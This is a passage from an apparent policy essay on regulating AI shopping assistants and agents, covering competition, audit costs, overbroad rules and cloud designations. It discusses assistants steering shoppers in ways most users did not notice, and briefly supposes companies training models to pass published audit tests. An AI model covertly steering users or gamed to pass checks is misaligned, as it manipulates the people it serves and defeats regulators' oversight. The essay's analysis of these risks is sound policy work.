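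Users can punish only the steering they notice, though, and most people in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment noticed none. Owens and Law report that, according to Walmart's chief executive, shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35 per cent more than others. That doesn't show that they noticed any steering. They may have had longer shopping lists, or Sparky may have persuaded them to buy more, but Walmart didn't lose sales in either case.

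Competition worked better in Erlei's experiment, where buyers had a guarantee of what each seller's AI was told to do. Published results from independent paired tests could provide a similar guarantee, so this objection is partly an argument for testing. The objection is weaker against a ban on commissions, because a company that wanted to compete on trust would have given them up anyway.

### Strict rules may favour large firms

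Fixed compliance costs are a greater burden for small companies. If an annual audit costs $200,000, a company with 100 million users pays a fifth of a cent per user, while one with 10,000 users pays $20. Taiwan's pharmacist exception had the same effect, because only busy clinics could afford to keep selling drugs. Exempting companies with fewer than a million users would spare them this cost but leave their users unprotected. A regulator could reduce the cost for the other companies by publishing a standard set of test tasks, although companies might then train their models to pass them.

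Such rules can easily apply too broadly. Warner's June draft, for example, defines anyone who runs an agent for their own use as a provider, so a hobbyist whose home-made agent used one of the new interfaces would have to register with the FTC.

ICLE (2026), a law-and-economics research centre, makes the opposite complaint, that governments will single out large companies for their size. It argues against designating Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, pointing out that Britain examined the same companies and chose voluntary commitments, and that the EU already has a separate law to help customers switch clouds. Those are reasons to doubt the designations, but easier switching helps only after a developer notices the agent's choice.
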